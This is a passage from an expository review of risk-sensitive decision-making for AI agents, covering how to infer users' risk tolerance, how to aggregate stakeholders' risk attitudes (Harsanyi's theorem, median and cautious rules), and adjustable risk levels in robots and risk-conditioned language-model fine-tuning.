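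Even an agent given the candidate level nearest to the user's can make very different choices from the user. For example, a gamble might pay 100 with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. A user with α = 0.05 values it at zero, but an agent with α = 0.1 values it at 50. If the alternative is a sure 40, the agent would choose the gamble and the user would choose the 40.

The algorithm's output doesn't reveal this. Its probabilities only compare the candidates with one another, so the probability of the nearest candidate approaches 1 even though that candidate is wrong. A developer could check for this by keeping back some of the user's answers and counting how many the winning candidate predicts. The 19 candidates also don't include the plain average, so the algorithm would have to assign a risk-neutral user some other attitude.

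### One choice, two explanations

Different combinations of reward and risk attitude can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver can drop back and take a penalty of 1, or stay close and face a 1% chance of a collision. A risk-neutral driver drops back if the penalty for a collision is more than 100. A driver with α = 0.1 gives the collision ten times its true weight, so they drop back if the penalty is more than 10. Someone who drops back could be a risk-neutral driver who assigns a collision a penalty of 150 or a risk-averse driver who assigns it 15.

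If the collision were certain, only the first of the two would accept a cost of 50 to avoid it. So it helps to estimate costs from moments without uncertainty, as in the driving study. But everyday records may contain few such moments, or the person may care about different things in those moments.

Estimating both the cost function and the risk attitude from the same choices is harder. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the driving study and proved that their method predicts a person's actions exactly if the cost function is known and has a suitable shape, and demonstrations are unlimited. When the cost function is unknown, they can't guarantee that the method separates it from the risk attitude. They suggest checking whether the cost estimates cluster tightly, a sign that the separation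 has worked.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating financial gains and losses as the reward. But their method would then attribute the caution of someone like Ben, from the first section, to distorted probabilities, when he is cautious because he values each extra dollar less than the last.

The reward is difficult to recover even when risk plays no part. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines a reward only up to an added term that depends on the situation. Knowing the reward doesn't fully reveal the risk attitude either. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, show that many utility curves can fit everything a person does in one environment but predict different choices in another. Observing the person in several environments narrows the range of possible curves.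 They leave the problem of learning the reward and the utility curve together for later work, and call it the most interesting and challenging version.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

An algorithm can mistake a person's errors for preferences, or treat real preferences as errors. In Lazzati and Metelli's example of the second mistake, a person may gamble on €150 or nothing when they have at least €1,000 in their wallet, but take a sure €50 when it is empty. If the algorithm ignores the wallet, these choices look inconsistent, and it may treat the pattern as noise.

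The strength of a preference is also hard to distinguish from the consistency of the answers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travel preferences, points out that rescaling the reward can have the same effect on choices as changing the amount of noise. Someone who often picks the worse option may have only a weak preference, or may have a strong one but answer carelessly.

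Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many questions, but mistakes in one direction may not. Suppose a risk-neutral user takes the safer portfolio whenever the tables are confusing. If this happens on 40% of questions, they still give the risk-neutral answer at least 60% of the time, which is enough for Liu and colleagues' theorem to apply. If it happens on 60% of questions, most of their answers will look cautious. The algorithm will then infer a cautious attitude, and more questions will only increase its confidence in that inference.

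Close calls are especially vulnerable to slight habits, such as favouring the first option. If a user follows their real preference only 53% of the time, such a habit can push that rate below half. Adding more candidates to the list creates more of these close calls. Gambling tasks are unreliable measures of risk tolerance even when people play for real money, so simulated users whose errors never favour one side are probably too easy a test. A trial with real people could detect this kind of habit by repeating some questions with the options swapped.

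### Learning from human comparisons

Developers often train agents on human comparisons. People pick the better of two results from the agent, and the algorithm learns a reward from their choices. This training usually doesn't capture people's risk attitudes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) combines it with CVaR. After each run, a person compares what the agent did with a fixed reference run. The algorithm uses the answers to estimate the reward, then looks for the policy with the highest CVaR under that reward. The level α is an input that someone has to choose before training starts, and the person's answers don't change it.

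The comparisons couldn't reveal α in any case, because people are comparing two runs that are already over. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a risk attitude has no effect on the best choice when there is no uncertainty. Two people with very different levels of risk aversion could agree on which of two finished journeys was better and still disagree about which route to take the next day. To learn α, the algorithm would have to ask people to choose between policies before the results are known, for instance by showing them how often each route makes travellers late.

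The chosen level also affects how much damage bad feedback can do. Ni and Lai derive an upper bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy when an attacker reverses some of the answers. The part of the bound due to reversed answers grows in proportion to 1/α, because CVaR can give a bad run up to 1/α times its normal weight. The part due to ordinary learning grows only with the square root of 1/α. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.1 therefore makes the first part ten times as large and the second about three times as large. These are worst-case limits, not measured losses, but they suggest that a developer who chooses a very cautious level should check people's judgements of the worst runs especially carefully.

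## How can several people's risk tolerances be combined into one level?

When an agent's choices affect several people, someone has to combine their risk tolerances into a rule the agent can follow. There are two ways to average the tolerances, and they can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose two stakeholders value gambles by CVaR, the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes, one with α = 0.1 and the other with α = 0.9. Their agent must choose between a sure 60 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing. If the agent averages their levels, it uses α = 0.5, values the gamble at 80, and takes it. The agent could instead average their valuations. The cautious stakeholder values the gamble at 0, because the worst tenth of its outcomes are all zeros, and the bolder one values it at about 89. The average is about 44, so the agent takes the sure 60.

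No single α can reproduce the averaged valuations across different gambles. On this gamble, α = 0.18 would give the same 44. But if the chance of winning drops to 50%, the stakeholders' valuations average 22, and matching that requires α = 0.64.

Averaging the levels can even produce a choice that both stakeholders reject. Consider two gambles with three possible results each:

| Gamble | Result with 10% chance | Result with 40% chance | Result with 50% chance | Value at α = 0.1 | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 0.9 |
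|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 18 | 54 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 44 |

Both stakeholders prefer A, but an agent with α = 0.5 picks B because it considers only the worst half of outcomes. Averaging the stakeholders' valuations can't produce this result, because if everyone values A more highly than B, A also has the higher average.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The α = 0.5 agent violates a requirement that economists call the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a group should prefer one option to another if every member does, and should be indifferent if every member is. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi worked out what this implies for groups facing risk. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) sets out his theorem and its assumptions. If the group and all its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities,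 and the Pareto principle holds, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for each.

The group must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, so its valuation of a gamble can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two gambles the group gets. Anyone who maximises expected utility values the coin flip halfway between the two gambles. This is true of each member and of the group, so the group's valuation must be a weighted sum of the members' valuations, plus a constant.

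A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people. It argues for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, because any other rule can lead to a choice that is worse for everyone. But the argument holds only if everyone maximises expected utility, and people who give the common answers to Allais's problem (see the first section) don't.

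The theorem doesn't supply the common scale either. Multiplying a person's utility function by ten doesn't change their choices, but it gives them ten times as much influence on the sum. Mongin and Pivato also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's objection that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are.

Even when the members agree on weights, combining their utilities usually doesn't give a single level. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) proves that a weighted sum of different CARA utilities is not a CARA utility. Suppose two members have risk aversion a = 0.002 and a = 0.02, and the group adds their utilities with equal weights. For small gambles, the group behaves as if a were about 0.018 around a payoff of zero, 0.013 around 100, and 0.002 around 500. Around 500, the cautious member's utility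 curve is almost flat, so the group's choices depend almost entirely on the bolder member's utility.

Adding utilities also makes risk attitudes affect choices that involve no risk. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines two patients and two medicines. One medicine will cure one patient and leave the other ill, and each patient has an equal chance of being the one cured. The other medicine will certainly half-cure both. The patients will both prefer the half-cure if they are risk-averse and the gamble if they are risk-seeking. A group that always respects such agreement must let the patients' risk attitudes determine whether "one cured, one ill" ranks above or below "both half-cured", even though neither outcome involves any uncertainty.

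A group's level of risk aversion is hard to define if the group must become more cautious whenever all its members do, which seems an obvious requirement. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) shows that this requirement and the Pareto principle together mean that one member's attitude has to decide everything, as long as the members' rankings of sure outcomes stay the same. The Pareto principle makes the group add its members' utilities, so its ranking of sure outcomes depends on how sharply their utility curves bend. The caution requirement rules out that dependence, so the two are compatible only if a single member has all the weight.

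An agent can either give 100 to one person and nothing to another, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of giving each of them 40 and a 10% chance of giving them nothing. If both people are risk-neutral and the agent adds their utilities, it chooses the sure 100 over the gamble's expected total of 72. If both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of money, the sure option scores 10 and the gamble scores 11.4. The agent therefore gambles on behalf of the more risk-averse pair, because their utilities also favour an equal split.

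People's answers often identify a range of risk-aversion levels instead of a single number, as answers to a price list do. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who are unsure of their own risk tastes and so each have several plausible utility functions. It also requires that the group not judge one gamble at least as good as another if no member does. The group must then keep a weighted sum for every combination of its members' plausible utility functions. An agent using this approach would work with a range of levels, and it could ask for guidance when the two ends of the range lead to different choices.

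### Members who weight probabilities differently

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to people who use CVaR or a power distortion, because they reweight probabilities and so depart from expected utility. For such people, the Pareto principle can conflict with dominance, the plausible requirement that the group prefer one option to another if the first turns out better whatever happens.

Suppose a cautious member with k = 2 has a ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and a risk-neutral member has a sure 40. Their agent can instead give the cautious member a sure 30 and the neutral member the ticket. The cautious member values the ticket at 25, so she prefers the sure 30. The neutral member values it at 50, so he prefers it to his 40. Both want the change, but it lowers their total from 140 to 130 if the coin lands heads, and from 40 to 30 if it lands tails.

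This conflict arises because the cautious member values every dollar equally and still dislikes the gamble. It would disappear if the member were like Ben from the first section, who values each extra dollar less than the last. Total money would then be a poor measure of how well things turned out, and a weighted sum of utilities would replace it.

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has argued that differences in risk attitude create a general dilemma of this kind, in which an agent sometimes has to choose between an option that everyone likes less and an option that is sure to turn out worse. In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Cibinel proposes resolving it by considering the complaints each person could make about a decision. This amounts to denying that people's welfare is all that matters when judging an outcome. In a later paper, Cibinel finds a drawback in such approaches,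 since they either neglect welfare in some way or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even in choices without risk.

*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) proves that a group can satisfy both the Pareto principle and dominance only if all its members maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. The theorem covers a broad class of attitudes to events whose probabilities people have to judge for themselves, and it assumes that each member cares about something that leaves all the others indifferent. Zuber notes that Mongin and Pivato had independently reached the same conclusion in a more general setting.

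The reason is easier to see in a table with a row for each person and a column for each way events could turn out. The Pareto principle lets the group judge each person's row separately, and dominance lets it judge each column separately. Together, they require the group's valuation to be a sum of separate values, one for each cell. Each person's valuation must then be a sum across their row, as it is in expected utility. Someone who uses CVaR or a power distortion has no fixed value for a cell, because the weight they give an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others in their row.

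The theorem is less of a problem when everyone shares the same outcome. If an agent's result is a single sum that every stakeholder wants to be larger, nobody cares about anything the others don't, and averaging their valuations satisfies both requirements. The dilemma matters when an agent's choices can help one person at another's expense.

Disagreements about the odds also cause trouble, because people may support the same option for incompatible reasons. For example, two people may both want to bet against each other because each expects to win. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) proves that even when disagreements are small, a group that follows the Pareto principle has to ignore at least one member unless everyone finds the same set of probabilities most plausible. A developer would do better to settle the probabilities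 first, from data where possible, and ask stakeholders only about their tolerance.

### Members who look at different quantiles

Some people may judge a gamble by a single quantile of its results. A person with quantile level τ = 0.05 looks only at the result that marks off the worst 5%, while a person with τ = 0.5 looks only at the median. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, studies how to combine such people's preferences. The candidate rules are spectral measures, which take a weighted sum of the quantiles. Both CVaR and an average of several people's CVaR valuations are spectral measures.

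Nguyen proves that a spectral measure satisfies the Pareto principle only if all its weight falls on levels that members hold. Suppose one member has τ = 0.05 and another has τ = 0.5. Two gambles can have equal values at both quantiles but different values at 0.2. Both members are then indifferent between the gambles, but a group that used τ = 0.2 would prefer one.

A group that insists on a single level must therefore adopt one member's level, which makes that member a dictator. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, the group still ignores everyone with a different level. A weighted average of the members' quantiles avoids this problem, as long as each level gets some weight.

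A weaker version of the Pareto principle, which applies only when the group compares a gamble with a sure amount, leaves more room for compromise. If every member prefers the gamble to a sure 40, the group must not value it below 40. Nguyen shows that any level between the members' lowest and highest satisfies this principle. The same is true of α, k and a, because moving any of them towards caution never raises a gamble's certainty equivalent. A compromise level is therefore much easier to defend when an agent accepts or rejects gambles one at a time than when it chooses between gambles, as with A and B above.

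A single level also works if all the gambles have the same shape and differ only in their average and spread. For bell-shaped results and three members with τ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, Nguyen calculates a group level of 0.165, lower than the plain average of 0.217. Nguyen converts each level into a distance from the mean (1.645, 1.282 and 0 standard deviations below it), averages those distances and converts the result back into a level. An investment committee might be able to use this method, but an agent that faces rare disasters can't, because a small chance of a huge loss changes the shape of the distribution.

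### When the group can share the outcome

The group levels discussed so far fall between the members' levels, but a group that can divide gains and losses among its members may be less risk-averse than any of them. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, credit Karl Borch with the general results on efficient risk sharing and Robert Wilson with asking how such a group makes decisions. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967), the group acts like a single person whose risk preferences combine those of its members by an explicit formula.

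For members with CARA, the formula is simple: their risk tolerances (R = 1/a) add up. Ten people with a = 0.01 have a tolerance of 100 each and 1,000 together, so they act as one person with a = 0.001. If they divide a gamble X equally, the sum of their certainty equivalents is

−10 · (1/0.01) · ln(E[exp(−0.01 · X/10)]) = −1,000 · ln(E[exp(−0.001 · X)]),

and the right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of one person with a = 0.001. One of these people alone would value a half chance of 1,000 at only about 69. A tenth of it is a half chance of 100, which each of them values at about 38, so together they value the whole gamble at about 380. This doesn't depend on pooling many independent gambles, as Thoma's argument about designers did. It works for a single gamble, because dividing a risk into small shares reduces the total premium.

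Members of a group should share a risk in proportion to their risk tolerances. A teaching example, *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), has two partners, Alice with a risk-aversion coefficient (a) of 0.008 and Ralph with one of 0.002. Their tolerances, the reciprocals of these coefficients, are 125 and 500, so Alice should take a fifth of the risk and Ralph the rest. Their combined tolerance is 625, which gives the partnership a coefficient of 0.0016. For a normally distributed payoff with a variance of 1,000, the risk premium would be 4 for Alice alone, 1 for Ralph alone and 0.8 for the partnership. An agent that used the average of their coefficients, 0.005, would apply a premium of 2.5 and turn down some gambles that both partners would be glad to share.

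With other utility curves, risk tolerances don't simply add up. Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013), in *Collective risk aversion*, study pairs of people whose aversion depends on the size of a gamble relative to their wealth. Making one of them more tolerant can raise or lower the pair's tolerance, depending on the pair's total wealth. But adding up certainty equivalents doesn't depend on the CARA formula. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, show that under two further technical conditions, this is the only rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and makes a household less risk-averse than each of its members.

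The reduction in risk aversion disappears if the harm falls on one person. Suppose a project has an even chance of losing 300. If ten people with a = 0.01 share the loss equally, each would pay about 16 to avoid their part, or 161 in total. If one of them bears it alone, that person would pay about 236. An agent with a = 0.001 would use 161 in both cases, so it would accept the project for a gain of 170. That is a good decision if the ten share the loss, but if one person bears it alone, the gain is less than the 236 that person would pay to avoid it.

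Adding tolerances therefore suits a group like the one Pratt and Zeckhauser describe, whose members must all agree on which risk to take and how to divide the payoff. A pedestrian injured by a car can't share the injury with its passengers. For harms that can't be shared, the developer shouldn't add tolerances, however many people benefit from the agent.

### Practical rules and misreporting

A developer who asks stakeholders for their tolerances also has to consider whether they will answer honestly. Nguyen leaves strategic misreporting as an open question for quantile levels, but simple rules for combining tolerances are easy to check. Suppose three stakeholders have k = 1.1, 1.3 and 2, and the most cautious, whose k is 2, exaggerates by reporting 3.6. The table shows how the group would value a 50% chance of 100, which she values at 25.

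| Rule | Value with honest reports | Value after she exaggerates | Does she gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the levels | 36.2 | 25.0 | Yes |
| Average of the valuations | 37.4 | 31.8 | Yes |
| Median level | 40.6 | 40.6 | No |
| Most cautious member's level | 25.0 | 8.2 | No, the agent becomes too cautious for her |

If the levels are averaged, she gets exactly the agent she wants, and the bolder members have a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. Averaging the valuations instead limits how far exaggeration can move the result, because nobody can value a gamble below its worst result or above its best. With many stakeholders, one report therefore has little effect on the average, though an organised group could still shift it.

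Members can't gain by exaggerating when the agent uses the median, because a member can move the median only by reporting a level on the opposite side of it from their true level, which moves it further from the level they want. With an odd number of members, the median also removes the ambiguity in averaging, because the median level gives the median valuation whichever parameter the developer uses. Since the agent then has some member's actual level, it never goes against a unanimous preference.

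This protection depends on members preferring levels closer to their own. They do when the agent chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, because if two agents' levels are on the same side of a member's, the closer agent agrees with the member at least as often as the other does. But when the agent chooses between two gambles, a member may prefer a more distant level. In the choice between A and B, the stakeholder with α = 0.1 would rather have an agent with α = 0.9 than one with α = 0.5.

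The median's main weakness is that it gives everyone's answer equal weight, even when some people face more harm than others. If two passengers and one pedestrian report their tolerances for collisions, the passengers can outvote the person most likely to be hurt. Using the most cautious member's level protects the pedestrian, and it gives bolder members no reason to lie, since exaggerating their tolerance can't make the agent less cautious. But it lets one person set the agent's level with a malicious or careless answer. Measurement error also makes the level too cautious. If 100 people have the same tolerance and their answers contain bell-shaped errors, the most cautious answer will be about 2.5 standard deviations too cautious on average. I would keep this rule for small groups in which anyone could suffer a serious harm that nobody can share or compensate for.

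Another option from Clatterbuck and colleagues' list is deference with guardrails, which gives users the level they want within bounds set by the developer or a regulator. If the bounds are k = 1.2 and k = 2, a user who wants 1.5 gets it and a user who wants 1.1 gets 1.2. The result is the median of the two bounds and the user's level, so the user has no reason to misreport. But if whoever sets the bounds relies on submissions from industry or campaign groups, those groups will have a reason to exaggerate.

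Companies sometimes narrow the bounds to a single level. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, describes the "subscription model", in which a firm declares its utility curve, perhaps in its charter, and employees and shareholders accept it by joining. Misreporting isn't a problem because nobody has to report a tolerance. But this is fair only to people who are free to stay out, and pedestrians can't opt out of the risk level set for the car.

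People can also gain by misreporting their tolerances when a risk is shared in proportion to them. If one of the ten people who share a half chance of 1,000 claims a tolerance of 200 when it is really 100, her share rises from 10% to 18%. She values that share at about 54, up from 38, while the value of each other person's share falls to between 35 and 36. She gains by overstating her tolerance because this gamble carries no risk of loss. If it did, she might gain by understating it.

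In research on voting rules, "distortion" means the amount of total benefit that a rule can lose because voters report only rankings. It is unrelated to the distortion functions that reweight probabilities.

Giving each user their own level avoids having to combine tolerances, and users have little reason to lie about their tolerance if they bear the results themselves. But when the results all go to one owner, separate levels can leave that owner with less. Suppose a firm runs a cautious agent with k = 2 and a risk-neutral one. The cautious agent takes a sure 40 over a half chance of 100, while the neutral agent turns down a sure 48 for an identical gamble. The firm ends up with 40 plus one gamble. If each agent had made the opposite choice, the firm would have had 48 plus one gamble.

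Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that a firm can rule out such losses only if all its agents use the same rule, and that rule must be a CARA certainty equivalent or a weighted average of several. Expected value qualifies as the limiting case a = 0, but CVaR at a level between 0 and 1 doesn't, even if every agent uses the same level. A firm whose managers disagree about a could therefore have all its agents use the average of the managers' certainty equivalents. Separate levels make more sense for a travel or health assistant, where each user bears the outcome of their own agent's choices.

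## Can one trained agent offer its risk level as an adjustable setting?

A developer who can't find one risk-aversion level that suits everybody could train an agent whose level people can change afterwards. One way is to have the agent learn the full distribution of returns and reweight it when it acts. The other is to train a policy that takes the level as an input. Robots and small language models trained in the second way change their behaviour when the setting changes, but it is less clear how much they gain over a single, well-chosen level.

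### Reweighting a learned distribution

In the Atari experiments by Dabney and colleagues, the network takes a quantile as an input and estimates the return at that quantile for each action. To act on CVaR at α = 0.25, the agent averages its estimates for quantiles below 0.25 and picks the action with the highest average. Moving to α = 0.5 changes which estimates the agent averages and requires no new training.

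However, the return from an action depends on what the agent does next, so a learned distribution assumes that the agent then follows one particular policy. Suppose route A gives a sure 35, while route B leads to a choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100. A risk-neutral agent would gamble after taking B, so it learns that B returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. If an operator then sets α = 0.5, the agent values B at zero and takes A. The best plan at that level is to take B and then the sure 40. The agent would choose the 40 if it reached that choice, but its estimates for B still assume that it would gamble.

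Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this mismatch by using the desired weighting during training. Their agent scores each action by a blend of its average return and its worst returns. The algorithm also uses this score to predict the agent's next action when it updates the distribution of returns, so the learned distribution depends on the blend, although they say that the blend affects only the agent's actions. Changing the blend after training would therefore bring the mismatch back.

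Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that reweighting can fail badly. They used risk-neutral training to teach a simulated boat to reach a goal past obstacles and hidden whirlpools, and changed α only when testing it on 150 new layouts at each difficulty.

| CVaR level α during the test | Success, easy layouts | Success, hard layouts |
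|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |

The boat failed mostly by hitting something or leaving the area, not by hesitating. On easy layouts at α = 0.25, only 1.3% of runs timed out, so about 68% ended in one of those two ways. This was the most cautious setting, and it was also the most dangerous. The mismatch could explain this, but the network may also have estimated the worst returns poorly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

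Zhang and colleagues improved the results by varying the weights on the quantiles early in training. On easy layouts, the boat then succeeded 94.7% of the time at α = 0.5, but only 8.7% at α = 0.25. Their best method assumed the worst weighting within a small distance of equal weights, which raised success on hard layouts to 86.7%. By their measure of distance, CVaR is ln(1/α) from neutral, so the limit they chose, 0.005, is as close to neutral as α = 0.995, and far closer than any of the cautious CVaR settings they tested.

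### Keeping track of rewards so far

Even an agent trained at the right risk level can miss the best plan if it ignores what it has already earned. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent either nothing or 60, and it then chooses between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100. At α = 0.75, the goal is to maximize the average of the worst three-quarters of outcomes. The best plan is to gamble after getting nothing and take the 40 after getting 60. The total is then zero a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, so the average is 66.7. An agent that doesn't know the result of the coin flip can do no better than take the 40 every time, which lowers the average to 60.

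*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites a more general result by Lim and Malik. They found that an agent that always picks the action with the highest CVaR at the current step can miss both the best plan for the total return and the best plan when CVaR is applied afresh at each step.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) fix this by giving the agent a running total called stock, which is a starting amount plus its rewards so far. An agent that starts with a stock of −100 and minimises its average shortfall below zero is in effect aiming for a total reward of 100. In the coin-flip example, this leads it to the best plan for α = 0.75. The starting stock also works as a setting. They trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and got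 it to reach various specific scores by changing its starting stock.

In the standard formula for CVaR, α affects only which target is best, so one agent that has learned to aim for every target can in principle work at every risk level. In the example, the best target is 160 for α = 1, 100 for α = 0.75 and 40 for α = 0.25. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes such an algorithm, which trains from random starting budgets and then searches for the best one. This is the most principled way to make CVaR adjustable, but the agent must learn how to act in every combination of situation and running total.

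### Training with the level as an input

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, introduced an alternative, which is to train one policy across a range of risk levels. Their wheeled robot earned reward for moving towards a series of waypoints and lost 10 points for each collision. The algorithm drew a level at random at the start of each training episode and kept it until the end. It fed this level to both the policy and the network that estimates returns. The estimates for α = 0.25 could therefore be based on the robot continuing to act on α = 0.25, which removes the mismatch in the example with two routes. The method doesn't give the robot a running total of its rewards.

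The best version also drew new risk levels when it learned from stored experience, so the robot could learn about many levels from a single recorded movement. After 5,000 training episodes, Choi and colleagues tested it in 50 new simulated environments. In one test the robot could see only ahead, and in the other it had sparse distance readings from all directions.

| Agent | Collisions per episode, view ahead | Reward, view ahead | Collisions per episode, sparse readings | Reward, sparse readings |
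|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Adjustable, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Adjustable, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| Adjustable, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Ordinary algorithm | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

With sparse readings, moving the setting from neutral to 0.25 cut collisions by about two-thirds and lowered the reward by only 3%. With the view ahead, going below 0.5 lowered the reward without any clear drop in collisions. The adjustable robot also had far fewer collisions than the ordinary one when both were risk-neutral, so the improvement can't all be due to caution. Learning the return distribution probably helped too.

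The researchers also trained separate robots at fixed risk levels of α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. The adjustable robot had fewer collisions than these robots in three of the four comparisons, so making the risk level adjustable did not obviously increase collisions. They also tried making the collision penalty adjustable instead of the risk level. With the view ahead, doubling the penalty hardly changed the number of collisions (1.58 instead of 1.60).

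Choi and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot along a 54-metre office course, once in each direction. At α = 0.25, the adjustable robot finished in 107 and 114 seconds without a collision. The specialist trained at the same level also avoided collisions but took 141 and 128 seconds. The ordinary robot collided five times. Two runs per setting are too few to rank the methods, but they show that the setting can work outside simulation.

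### A walking robot that refuses a command

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave the operator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, a similar setting. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot descended steep stairs safely on every attempt when set to be risk-averse, but usually fell when set to be risk-seeking. However, the risk-averse robot would not climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. The risk-seeking robot tried both whenever the operator commanded it, usually getting over the barrier but often crashing in the pit.

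The shortest route went down the stairs, over the barrier and into the pit, so no single setting suited the whole route. This is the clearest case for an adjustable level among the robot studies, because the operator could choose a cautious setting on the stairs and a bold one at the barrier. Schneider and colleagues also tested the policy on the real robot, which did not attempt a large step in the risk-averse setting but did in the risk-seeking one.

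Too much caution can keep a robot from doing its task. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), researchers commanded a real four-legged robot to walk at full speed up a ramp and across grass that hid soccer cones. At α = 0.05, the more cautious setting, the robot stopped advancing on the ramp and when a cone trapped its foot. At α = 0.25, it took larger steps and walked steadily. An ordinary policy was faster but lost its balance more often. The robot in this project can also choose among its risk levels while it operates. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes a robot that switches policies when it estimates that the risk has changed. Such automatic changes raise other problems, however.

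A developer can also keep the risk setting outside the trained network. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) describes a damaged robot with one component that predicts the outcomes of possible routes and another that picks a route. Operators can change the acceptable risk by adjusting the second component's safety margin, without retraining the first. When the acceptable risk was lowered, the robot chose fewer impossible routes but also abandoned more missions. The paper didn't compare this design with a risk-conditioned policy, which it acknowledges could learn to switch routes directly.

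### Risk-conditioned fine-tuning of a language model

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues at Tulane University (a different team from the one behind the questioning algorithm) applied the idea to language models. A model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on human feedback raises their average score, which can leave a few very bad answers among many good ones. The new objective raises the average of the worst answers instead, for a range of levels at once:

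maximise E_α E_x [CVaR_α(G)].

Here x is a prompt, α is a random risk level, and G is an answer's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Earlier risk-averse fine-tuning used a similar objective but needed a separate model for each α.

To find the worst answers, the method needs a cut-off, which comes from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − G, 0)] }.

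For a 50% chance of 100 at α = 0.8, the best cut-off is η = 100, which gives 100 − 50/0.8 = 37.5, as in the first section. A small threshold network predicts η from the prompt and the level. Training raises the prediction when the share of answers below it is less than α, and lowers it when the share is greater.

An answer that scores above the cut-off η earns η, however good it is, while an answer below it earns η minus 1/α for each point of shortfall. With α = 0.2 and a cut-off of 5, answers that score 6 and 8 both earn 5, and an answer that scores 4 earns nothing. The model therefore gains much more from improving bad answers than good ones.

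Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the level to the model:

- **Prompt:** a sentence before the user's text states α and explains it.
- **Output layer:** α changes the calculation that turns the model's final internal state into word probabilities.
- **Attention layers:** α changes the calculations that combine information from different parts of the text.

The second and third methods leave the original model frozen and add five sets of small corrections, which a small network mixes according to α. Both methods controlled risk better than the prompt, even though the researchers had also trained the model that received its level in the prompt. The attention version was slightly better than the output version and added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time, so the researchers used it for the main experiments.

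### Levels the model had not trained on

Liu and colleagues trained the model on α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it on the levels in between. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst fraction α. They used three tasks: avoiding harmful replies (Safe-RLHF), writing positive film reviews (IMDB) and avoiding toxic language (RealToxicityPrompts). Higher scores are better in all three.

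| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | IMDB, α = 0.2 | IMDB, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
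| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

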